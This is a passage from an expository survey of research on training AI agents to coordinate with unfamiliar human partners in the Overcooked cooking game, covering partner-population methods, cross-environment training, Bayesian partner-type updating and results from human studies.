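All the methods so far build a population first and then train the agent, so they may produce many partners that the agent already handles well. Li and colleagues' method, COLE, repeatedly searches for difficult partners. It keeps a table of scores for every pair in a growing population and gives more weight to members that coordinate badly with the rest. It then trains a new member mostly with these difficult partners, adds it to the population and updates the table.

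A quarter of the new member's practice is self-play. When Li and colleagues removed the self-play, the agent did worse with skilled partners in four of the five kitchens. In one recorded game, the agent and a skilled partner carrying a plate blocked each other for about 11 seconds.

The researchers tested COLE with 130 students. Each student played in all five kitchens with the COLE agent and with one other agent, trained by self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play or MEP. COLE scored highest in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. The students also preferred it overall. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE, their ratings averaged 0.88 against self-play and 0.68 against MEP.

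MEP did slightly better in Coordination Ring. Li and colleagues found that this was because the MEP agent always went round counterclockwise, so people quickly learned how to keep out of its way. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which led to more conflicts. An agent that adapts can evidently be harder to work with than a rigid one if its partner is also adapting and can't predict what it will do.

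### Regret

A low score is a poor guide to the agent's weaknesses, because some partners would do badly with anyone. Wang and colleagues use regret instead:

regret = J(partner, best response to the partner) − J(partner, agent).

Carroll and colleagues also estimated regret when they compared their agents with the gold standard. A partner who stands in a corner of Forced Coordination scores zero with every teammate, so the agent's regret is zero too. Regret is high only when some other teammate could have done much better with the same partner.

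Maximising regret can still produce saboteurs, since a partner can cooperate with its best response and fail on purpose with the agent. Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, therefore also rewards the partner for what it achieves with its best response. It looks for the partner with the highest value of

regret + λ × J(partner, best response to the partner).

This guarantees a minimum level of competence. Let R-max be the highest return that any partner can achieve with its best response, and R-min the lowest return that any partner can achieve with the agent. The partner who achieves R-max has a total of at least λ × R-max, even if the agent does equally well with it. Whichever partner training selects must match this total, and it follows that its return with its best response is at least

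(λ × R-max + R-min) / (λ + 1).

If R-max is 200, R-min is 0 and λ is 3, the partner must be able to earn at least 150 with a suitable teammate. But it could still become useless in situations that arise only when it plays with the agent. ROTATE therefore applies the objective from every situation that comes up in training, not just from the start of the game. It alternates between creating partners and training the agent, and keeps earlier partners in the pool. In Overcooked and a food-collecting game, its agents did significantly better with unfamiliar teammates than the alternatives did.

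No amount of training with simulated partners can remove all regret. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two players must each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. Any fixed choice fails with one of these partners, and the agent has no time to find out which one it has.

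### Searching among cooperative partners

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* objects that mixed-play leaves the cause of sabotage in place, because the objective still rewards partners for failing together. Its own method, GOAT, restricts the search to partners that a generative model has learned from cooperative play. Training works as follows:

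1. Train a generative model, of the kind used in GAMMA, on 100,000 games between MEP partners, then freeze it.
2. Let a second network, the adversary, choose a latent code. The frozen model turns the code into a partner.
3. Pair this partner with a copy of itself and then with the agent. The difference between the two scores is the estimated regret.
4. Update the adversary to choose codes with higher regret and the agent to reduce it, then repeat.

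The adversary can select partners but can't change how they play, so it can't teach them a handshake. During training, it concentrated on one group of partners, then moved to another, probably because the agent had learned to handle the first. When its only goal was to minimise the agent's score, the adversary mostly stayed with unproductive partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

Unlike ROTATE, GOAT estimates regret by comparing the agent with a copy of the partner instead of a best response to the partner, so it can miss regret. For example, two cooks who only carry onions will never serve a soup, so they score zero together. GOAT then finds no regret for an agent paired with one of these cooks, even if another agent could have done well by bringing plates and serving the soup.

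In one study, 40 people each played six rounds with six different agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, GOAT didn't differ significantly from GAMMA (p = 0.349) or from an agent trained directly with MEP partners. The researchers think all three were close to the highest possible score there.

The size of the difference in Multi-strategy Counter is more informative than its reported significance. Another comparison in the study has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which a few dozen games could hardly produce, so the analysis probably treated many observations from each game as independent.

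### Evidence that more variety helps

Teiletche and colleagues define variety in terms of strategies people would recognise. Their method, PopGen, prompts a language model to write many descriptions of how someone might play, then to choose the best. It then turns each description into a short program that controls a partner. A second model checks whether the program's behaviour during play fits the description, and an adviser model suggests corrections.

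The researchers measured diversity by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between all pairs. To test whether diversity helps, they trained Overcooked agents with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct partners. Every pool had eight partners, with copies filling any remaining places, and they repeated each version five times.

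When trained with one or two distinct partners, every agent failed completely with at least one of the unfamiliar test partners. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult test partner rose sharply, reaching as much as 39. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average across all test partners by 34%, and the gains levelled off after that. Diversity levelled off at the same point, so the later descriptions were probably variations on strategies already in the pool.

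Agents trained with PopGen partners also had the highest average scores in all four games, but their lead over CoMeDi was within the error bars in Overcooked and one other game. In Overcooked, they divided their work fairly evenly between loading onions, starting pots, collecting soup and serving, while loading onions made up 68% of the CoMeDi agent's subtasks.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about people. The test partners were fixed programs with clearly distinct strategies, the kind of variety PopGen is designed to produce. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that a human study is still needed. The diversity score is also based on the programs' text descriptions, not on how they play, and in Overcooked the programs' behaviour matched their descriptions only 63% of the time.

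### Evidence that it need not

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues found that greater diversity worsened coordination, though they had expected it to help. Their experiment appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They sorted Overcooked teams by the number of onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in the pot. A search algorithm then tried to find the best team for each of up to 1,000 combinations of these numbers.

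They trained agents with this population and four others, then tested the agents in six kitchens with unfamiliar simulated partners. One of the other populations came from Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), which gives partners random preferences for particular subtasks.

| Partner population | Spread of skill | Spread of subtasks | Coordination score | Cost of swapping partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
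| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 0.38 | 11.84 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 0.47 | 9.82 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 0.46 | 6.59 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 0.51 | 32.81 |
| The new population | 4.77 | 10.34 | 0.24 | −8.55 |

The new population had the widest spread of subtasks and produced the worst coordination. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between subtask spread and coordination was −0.4, but without the new population it would be 0.2. The comparison also favours HSP, since the test partners came from a similar method.

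The spread of skill among partners helps reconcile these results with the other evidence. All the partners in the new population started from the same trained agent, and their skill varied much less than in the other populations. Strouse and colleagues had already found that an agent trained without the less skilled copies did far worse. A population that is the most diverse by one measure can therefore be the least diverse by another, and the variety it lacks may be the kind that matters.

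Hedayatian and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They paired each agent with one of its training partners, replaced that partner halfway through the game, and measured how much less reward the team earned than with the same partner throughout. If an agent has adjusted to its partner, the team should earn less after the swap. The team with the agent from the new population didn't, so that agent had probably learned one general way of playing that ignored who its partner was. Across the five populations, the reward lost by swapping partners had a correlation of 0.7 with coordination. With so few populations this result is weak too, but it gives a plausible reason why variety might fail. When partners differ too much for the agent to tell them apart, it may do best in training by ignoring the differences.

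### Do the simulated partners resemble people?

The diversity scores above compare simulated partners with one another, not with people, so a population can score highly while leaving out a common human strategy. For example, Liang and colleagues' CoMeDi partners never cooked with tomatoes. GOAT has the same limitation, because its adversary can only find strategies that the generative model has learned.

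Sarkar and colleagues are among the few who have compared a population of simulated partners with human play. They trained a classifier to recognise CoMeDi's eight conventions and applied it to 5,000 situations from the games with people in Coordination Ring. It assigned 2,349 of them to one convention with a probability above 50%. Half of these matched the convention that plain self-play had found, and three of the eight conventions hardly appeared. Of the 25 people, 20 followed the self-play convention more than any other, but nobody used only one convention throughout.

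Sarkar and colleagues conclude that knowing several conventions made the agent more reliable, and the mixture of conventions in each person's play supports this. But the classifier could only choose among strategies that CoMeDi had generated. More than half of the situations didn't clearly match any of these strategies. They may include situations where people followed habits that the population lacked, and others where all the conventions would lead to the same action.

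In tests with people, the Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and COLE agents all did better overall than agents trained by self-play, so varied partners help even when nobody has checked how closely they resemble people. A designer still needs to estimate the probability p, which CoMeDi leaves out, to find out which human strategies are missing or how much weight each simulated partner should get. Estimating p requires observing people, which Strouse and colleagues had hoped to avoid in training.

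## Does training in many different environments fix it?

Agents trained with simulated populations usually practise in the same kitchen where researchers later test them. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent to play in arbitrary kitchen layouts instead. They conjectured that the agent might then have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use, in which case self-play might be good enough.

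The weak version of the conjecture is that an agent trained in many kitchens will be less brittle, which should hold because it will meet more situations. The strong version is that the agent will also drop its arbitrary conventions, which is less obvious.

### Self-play in generated kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran the experiment. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains an agent with copies of itself but varies the kitchen from game to game. It looks for the policy π with the highest value of

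average over kitchens m of J(π, π, m),

where J(π, π, m) is the return when two copies of π play in kitchen m. A program generates the kitchens as follows:

1. Choose one of the five original layouts at random and remove everything except the walls.
2. Place an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where a cook can reach them, then add a second set on the remaining walls.
3. Put the cooks in random positions, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen.
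4. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time, and start again if its objects match those of a test kitchen.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens, far too many to memorise. A routine such as "go to the third cell from the left and interact" fails when the pot is somewhere else, so training favours policies that find the pot wherever it is. However, varying the kitchens doesn't rule out every convention, because "always walk clockwise" works in any ring-shaped kitchen as long as both cooks do it.

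Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small game where two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward by standing on different green squares. A pair trained by self-play settles on who goes up and who goes down, so each player fails with a partner who learned the opposite. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails when the squares move. The researchers randomized the starting positions and green squares when training their own agent, leaving out the arrangement used in the test. With new partners it scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 that a perfect response would earn.

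They then added a pair of pink squares, so the players also had to choose the same colour. The agent's score in the fixed arrangement fell to 0.404. It still beat the population-trained agent (0.251) and the self-play agent (0.083), but having more equally good solutions evidently made coordinating with a stranger harder.

In Overcooked, the new agents averaged about 131 points in cross-play across the five original kitchens. They had never trained in those exact kitchens, but they beat agents that had, including agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and with Yan and colleagues' method, which makes the training partner act partly at random. Agents trained with those two methods scored zero in 100 other generated kitchens. Extra training in one original kitchen improved the new agent's cross-play there but worsened it in unfamiliar kitchens.

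### What people thought of the agent

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific. Half played in the Counter Circuit kitchen and half in Coordination Ring, for 200 timesteps with each agent. The cross-environment agent had not trained in the test kitchen, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent and the agent trained with Yan and colleagues' method had. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < 0.001) but lower than the agent trained with Yan and colleagues' method.

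Despite its lower score, people rated the cross-environment agent as the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable partner, and the least frustrating. The version with extra training in the test kitchen also got significantly better ratings than Yan and colleagues' agent (p < 0.01). The cross-environment agent had the fewest collisions with people, and Jha and colleagues observed that it was better at getting out of their way. They suggest that this may explain the lower score, because an agent that adapts to a person will also adapt to a poor plan.

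The study suggests that agents can learn generally useful behaviour, such as making room for a partner, without practising with different partners. It doesn't show that they have learned human conventions.

### Varying the partners as well

Jha and colleagues also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by making the training partner act at random half the time. The average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think the extra noise would require a larger network and longer training.

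*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a more successful combination, called Cross-Environment Co-Play. The researchers first built a partner population as in Fictitious Co-Play, from early, middle and late copies of six self-play agents, but trained those agents across generated kitchens. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent's training maximises

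average over kitchens m and partners q of J(agent, q, m) − λ × prediction loss,

where λ sets the importance of prediction.

The agent's network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose an action, and another uses z and that action to predict the next state of the kitchen. The prediction loss is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gave more probability to the state that came next.

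The next state depends on the rules, the agent's action and the partner's action. The agent's action is already part of the input, so accurate prediction requires z to contain information about how the kitchen works and what the partner is likely to do. Suppose half of the partners always walk clockwise and half anticlockwise. If z contains nothing about the partner's earlier moves, the best prediction gives each direction 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If z records that this partner has been walking clockwise, the network can give clockwise 95% and reduce the loss to 0.05. The policy has the same z as input, so it can use this information to keep out of the partner's way.

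### Conventions that survive in varied environments

The researchers tested Co-Play in a foraging game where two players earn reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. They varied the goal positions in training and held some back for the test. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. The agent trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions well with a familiar partner, but did worse with an unfamiliar one. When both the partners and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as the Co-Play agent.

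This is strong evidence that training in varied environments isn't enough to remove conventions. The agent did well in the new positions with a familiar partner, so unfamiliar surroundings alone can't explain the drop.

Conventions also appeared in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, when self-play agents trained across kitchens held an onion in the bottom left corner, some preferred to start clockwise and others anticlockwise. These differences make the agents useful as a partner population.

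### Co-Play with 73 people

The researchers then recruited 73 people on Prolific and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played six games of 200 timesteps in random order, one with the Co-Play agent and one with each of five agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than all the others across the two kitchens, even though it hadn't trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. People also rated it the most adaptive and said it was less frustrating and got in their way less.

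The comparison didn't include Yan and colleagues' method, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation in the earlier study with people. It also didn't separate the effect of the partners from that of the prediction loss. Removing the prediction loss clearly lowered scores with other AI agents, but the researchers didn't test that version with people.

To see what z contained, they trained a simple classifier to tell from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its accuracy was better than chance and improved as the game went on. When they applied it to games with people, those it classed as late copies reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the classes matched experience only loosely.

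The Co-Play agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot further away contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, probably because it can rely on the partner to bring another onion. With an unskilled partner, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete a soup.

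The same classification didn't work on the network of an agent trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation, but that agent had trained with neither the varied partners nor the prediction loss. Varied partners may be enough by themselves. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, agents with memory learned to represent their partners' abilities in Overcooked without an added prediction task.

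### Less varied partners, better results

The researchers also measured how differently eight agents from each population acted in the same situations. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as TrajeDi does, but compared single actions instead of whole sequences of play. The table shows the average across the five original kitchens and the lowest value for any pair of partners in any kitchen.

| Partner population | Average diversity | Most similar pair |
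|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

On average, the Co-Play partners were less varied than CoMeDi's, yet training with them produced a better agent. One reason may be that variety was measured within one kitchen at a time, which leaves out the range of kitchens in which the agent met its partners. Like TrajeDi's measure, this one also counts differences that don't affect coordination. The methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that less variety helped.

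### Blocking parts of the kitchen for the partner

Varying the environment normally requires a program that can generate new ones. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect in a fixed kitchen by penalising a training partner for approaching certain states. The partner's reward becomes

normal reward − α × (sum over blocked states b of 1 / (distance from b + ε)),

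where α sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state lies on the partner's usual route, the partner has to find another way to make soup. The agent itself receives the normal reward and isn't told which states are blocked. It trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners.

Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, could make the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces reward and gradually chooses those with larger reductions less often.

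Kang and colleagues compared cross-play scores in the original kitchens:

| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 479 | 251 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |

In Counter Circuit, State Blocking's score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners. In a study with 40 people, State Blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. These results suggest that much of the benefit of varied environments can come from the different habits they produce in partners.

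State Blocking had some advantages in this comparison. Kang and colleagues trained a separate State Blocking agent for each kitchen and chose the penalty settings using cross-play scores in the same kitchens, while Cross-Environment Cooperation used one agent for all of them. Still, Fictitious Co-Play also beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in four kitchens. Jha and colleagues had found that Cross-Environment Cooperation did better on average, so the advantage of varied kitchens over varied partners is not well established.

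### How new are the new kitchens?

Jha and colleagues' generator reuses the walls of the five test kitchens. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, object that this assumes knowledge of the test. In their benchmark, agents must train in generated kitchens that aren't based on the test layouts, then play in the original kitchens and others with unfamiliar shapes.

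The best agent on the benchmark was trained with PAIRED, a method in which a second network learns to design the training kitchens. It averaged 13 points in the original kitchens when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 217 for an agent trained in those kitchens. With unfamiliar partners, it often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random. It had particular trouble with narrow corridors and long distances between objects.

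Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in 32 kitchens outside the original set, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of one another. These agents averaged 0.46 points, while the PAIRED agent averaged 19.9. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the agents' skills depend heavily on familiar kitchen layouts.

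Some of the benchmark's difficulty comes from its training kitchens. About a quarter of the randomly generated ones were impossible to solve. Jha and colleagues had avoided this problem by checking that cooks could reach what they needed. The benchmark's agents also trained for fewer timesteps, about 400 million compared with 3 billion for Jha and colleagues' agents. Training across environments could therefore still work despite the poor results, which show only that a large number of kitchens isn't enough if the kitchens are unsuitable.

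A follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that chooses the kitchen and partner together. Each partner mixes the agent's own policy with random actions, in varying proportions. The program plays several games with each combination of kitchen and partner, then trains the agent on the combinations where the score varies most relative to its average. The agent therefore spends little time on combinations where it always fails or always does equally well. This method did better than the alternatives on the benchmark.

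### One game with one set of rules

All the kitchens in these studies share the same actions, recipe and reward. In Jha and colleagues' formal definition, kitchens differ only in their starting state. Cross-Environment Cooperation is therefore self-play from a wide range of starting positions, and much of its success may come from encountering more of the possible states during training. A household robot would also meet new tools and tasks, and training in kitchens with rearranged pots doesn't prepare it for those. The Co-Play paper suggests testing its method in kitchens where the cooks can't see everything, as in OvercookedV2.

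The studies with people also used short games, lasting 200 timesteps in the two cross-environment studies and 60 seconds in Kang and colleagues' study. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used games of 2,400 timesteps, or four minutes, partly to see how well agents adapted within a game. An agent that seems good in a short game may still repeat the same mistake throughout a longer one.

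## Can the agent correct its picture of the person while they work together?

An agent can correct its human model during a game, because everything its partner does is evidence of how that partner plays. The classical way to do this is the type-based method from ad hoc teamwork, in which the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which type of partner it is playing with.

### Updating a list of types

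Many later methods build on PLASTIC, a framework that Barrett and colleagues published in 2017. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) describes one form, in which the agent plays with a team and records each situation, its own action, the reward and what happened next. From these records it learns a policy for working with that team and a model that predicts the team's behaviour by looking up similar situations. It does this for every team it meets. When a new team arrives, the agent estimates how likely each team in its library is to resemble the new one.

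The agent can use these probabilities to choose the action with the highest average value across all types, or it can choose the best response to the most likely type alone. The choice matters when a mistake would do a lot of harm. Suppose walking through a passage scores 10 points if the partner steps aside and loses 30 otherwise, while waiting scores 0. If the agent gives 60% probability to the type that steps aside, walking scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points on average, so an agent that weighs both types waits, while one that considers only the most likely type walks.

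To see how quickly the probabilities change, take a ring-shaped kitchen and a list of two types. The "clockwise" type goes clockwise on 80% of its moves and the "counterclockwise" type on 30%. The agent starts with even odds, and Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(move | clockwise type) / P(move | counterclockwise type).

Each clockwise move multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. After ten in a row, the odds are about 18,000 to 1 in favour of the clockwise type.

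Now the person switches to going counterclockwise. Each counterclockwise move divides the odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, so the agent needs to see eight of them before it considers the counterclockwise type more likely. The agent takes longer to notice a change when the two have worked together for longer, and after 100 clockwise moves it would need to see 79 counterclockwise ones.

Mirsky and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to let the probabilities drift back towards their starting values. Fixed-share updating does this by mixing a little of a uniform belief into the result of every update. With a share of 10%,

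new probability = 0.9 × updated probability + 0.1 × 1/(number of types).

Ten clockwise moves then raise the probability of the clockwise type to only about 92%. One contrary move lowers it to 75% and a second lowers it to 46%, so two contrary moves are enough to reverse the belief.

The disadvantage is that the agent also reacts to noise. A partner who really is the clockwise type still moves counterclockwise one time in five, so any two consecutive moves have a 4% chance of both being counterclockwise. When that happens, the agent may switch to the wrong response even though its partner hasn't changed. The designer has to choose the size of the share, which amounts to an assumption about how often people change their strategy.

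### When the person matches no type

Suppose instead that the person goes each way half the time. Each pair of one clockwise and one counterclockwise move multiplies the odds that the person is the clockwise type by (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.76. After 50 of each, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 that the person is the counterclockwise type. The agent becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the person goes clockwise 30% of the time, because 30% is closer than 80% to the true 50%. Fixed-share updating prevents this certainty, but the agent's belief then swings with the person's latest moves.

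A longer list helps only if it includes something close to the person's strategy. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) describes an early method by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy in which experts designed the types. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a recurrent network on earlier interactions to estimate the probabilities, so the agent can identify a team even when it sees only part of its surroundings, but the agent still chooses among known teams and tasks. A version of PLASTIC uses observations of the new teammate to adjust an existing model, which can produce a type that wasn't on the list. This adjustment requires data, and the person may leave before the agent has enough.

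### TALENTS: types learned from recorded play

TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, learns its types from recordings of simulated partners:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings, as GAMMA does, but have the decoder predict the player's next several actions instead of only the next one.
2. Sort the latent codes into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separates them most cleanly. Each cluster becomes a type.
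3. Train an agent with partners generated from the clusters, and give it the label of its partner's cluster. The label makes some of the agent's actions more likely and others less so.
4. During play, let every cluster predict the partner's next action. Give more weight to clusters that predicted well, apply the fixed-share step, and use the response to the cluster with the most weight.

The weight update multiplies each cluster's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's actual action and η is a learning rate. When η is 1, this is Bayes' rule. The researchers chose not to use the encoder to estimate a partner's strategy directly because they expected its estimates to be unreliable for people, whose play may differ from the recordings.

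They tested the fixed-share step by replacing the simulated partner halfway through a game of 2,400 timesteps with one that had different preferences. An otherwise identical agent without the step couldn't update its belief to match the new partner and earned less in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, a shorter version of the same work, attributes this to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner. After 1,200 timesteps with that partner, the agent was in much the same position as the one that had seen 100 clockwise moves.

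The algorithm also has a mathematical guarantee, which compares it with the best sequence of types picked in hindsight with a limited number of switches. With a well-chosen share, the algorithm's total prediction loss exceeds that sequence's by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the length of the game. The researchers conclude that an agent with an entirely new partner does no worse than if it played the best response to the closest known strategy. But the guarantee covers the prediction of actions, and the best response to a type that predicts most of a person's moves may still be wrong at the moments that matter.

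In the human study, each of 119 participants played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA agent and one with an agent trained as a single best response to the whole population. The kitchens had two recipes, three cooking stations and orders with time limits. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response agent. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The reported degrees of freedom imply that the score analysis included about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64. Nobody played with a version of TALENTS that lacked fixed-share updating, so the study doesn't show how much of its advantage came from adapting during the game.

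With simulated partners, TALENTS did worse than the best-response agent in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can score alone. Many generated partners were ineffective, so the agent got too little reward when working with them to learn the task well.

### Specialists and inferred intentions

A single agent trained with many partners may come to ignore who its partner is, as Hedayatian and colleagues suspected after their swap tests. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with a 16-round game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong guess loses 1. Bob sees the right answer after each round, so he can learn Alice's code. A single Bob trained with a small pool of Alices adapted about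 as well as the researchers' own method, but one trained with a larger pool settled on a fixed way of playing.

Their method groups partners by how well they do when they swap teammates, then trains one best response for each group. It also trains a predictor for each group and another for the whole pool, which estimate what a partner intends to do next, such as taking an onion from the pile. During play, the agent finds the group whose predictor agrees most closely with the predictor for the whole pool and uses that group's best response. The method is named after theory of mind, the term psychologists use for the ability to infer what others think and intend.

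In Overcooked, this agent matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. It also gained more than the single best response from a larger pool of partners. Another agent, which used Bayesian updating to choose among specialists, more often took the same action as the unfamiliar partner's original teammate but scored lower on average. Agreement with an ideal teammate is evidently an imperfect guide to reward, perhaps because some actions matter much more than others. The researchers tested the method only with simulated partners, trained in much the same way as those in the pool.

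### Learning from corrections

A household robot may need to learn where somebody wants the plates more than how that person moves. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, simulate a task in which the person picks an object, the agent puts it somewhere, and the person corrects the placement. The agent keeps a table of scores for every combination of object and location. After a correction, it lowers the score of its own choice and raises the score of the person's:

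new scores = old scores − α × (agent's placement − corrected placement),

where α is the learning rate. To get sensible scores to start from, the researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the choices of 1,000 simulated people. With 25 objects and 25 locations, the agent initially placed 41% of the objects correctly. Each update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 400 million to retrain the transformer, so the robot doesn't keep the person waiting.

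The method needs no list of types during use, because repeated corrections can move the scores towards preferences that nobody in the training data had. After ten episodes, the researchers switched the simulated person to a different preference. The agent's accuracy then fell less than that of a retrained transformer or a table of scores learned from scratch, but in the largest version of the task it recovered more slowly than the transformer. The simulated person corrected every mistake immediately. Real people may let some mistakes go, and the agent would then treat a placement they only tolerated as one they wanted.

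### Does the agent need a separate model of its partner?

TALENTS and the method of Ni and colleagues both have components used only to identify the partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* instead trained an ordinary network with memory on task reward alone. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but an extra action let it assign its partner to either job.

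The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game the classifiers did no better than chance, but their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with its partner. An agent that had met equally varied partners but couldn't assign them jobs had less information about them in its memory, less even than an agent that had trained with only one partner. Meeting varied partners was therefore not enough on its own, and the agent learned about its partner when this knowledge could change what it did.

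In another test, halfway through a 600-timestep game, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at one job with one who was fast at the other. Soup production recovered after the swap in all three kitchens they tried, and the agent gave the new partner the job that suited it. However, half of the agent's training games had included a swap, and its partners always did the job it chose, which people might not do.

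A larger test gave much worse results. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer should improve during play just by reading the record of what has happened so far, with no change to its weights. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains on another agent's complete history of learning a task, so that the transformer may pick up the process of improvement itself. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of play. The benchmark also includes a version of AMAGO, which learns from the same recordings but aims directly for a high return.

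The agents trained on records of play with 80 partners in OvercookedV2 kitchens, including some where strangers have to develop a code for communicating as they play. In the test, the agents played 100 episodes with each of the partners that followed hand-written rules.

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
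| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The agents did no better in late episodes than in early ones. Longer histories, larger models and information about the partner's actions made little consistent difference.

Scores varied widely between partners, which the averages don't show. The most self-sufficient partners earned about 40 points in most familiar kitchens with any teammate, including the random baseline. With the least capable partners in one kitchen, Algorithm Distillation scored −18 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −23, while the random baseline scored zero. These are scores, not regret, so they don't show how much a better agent could have earned.

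The agents that assigned jobs had learned by trial and error, and their test partners differed from their training partners only in speed. Jing and colleagues' agents learned from recordings and then met partners that were built differently. Their failure probably wasn't due to the type of memory, because replacing the transformer with a recurrent network hardly changed the results. A network can therefore learn to model its partners without a separate component for doing so, but a long record of play doesn't ensure that it will.

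### When both sides adapt

Jing and colleagues kept each partner's policy fixed so that only the agent had to adapt. People adapt too, and two adaptive partners can get in each other's way. Suppose two cooks must choose the same one of two dishes and have just chosen different ones. Before the next attempt, the agent switches with probability a and the person with probability p. They match if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of

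a(1 − p) + p(1 − a).

If the agent and the person start with different choices and each always switches to the other's last choice, they will never match, even though each is acting sensibly. If the person always switches, the agent should keep its choice. An agent trained only with partners who never switch learns the opposite, because with them it always has to be the one to switch.

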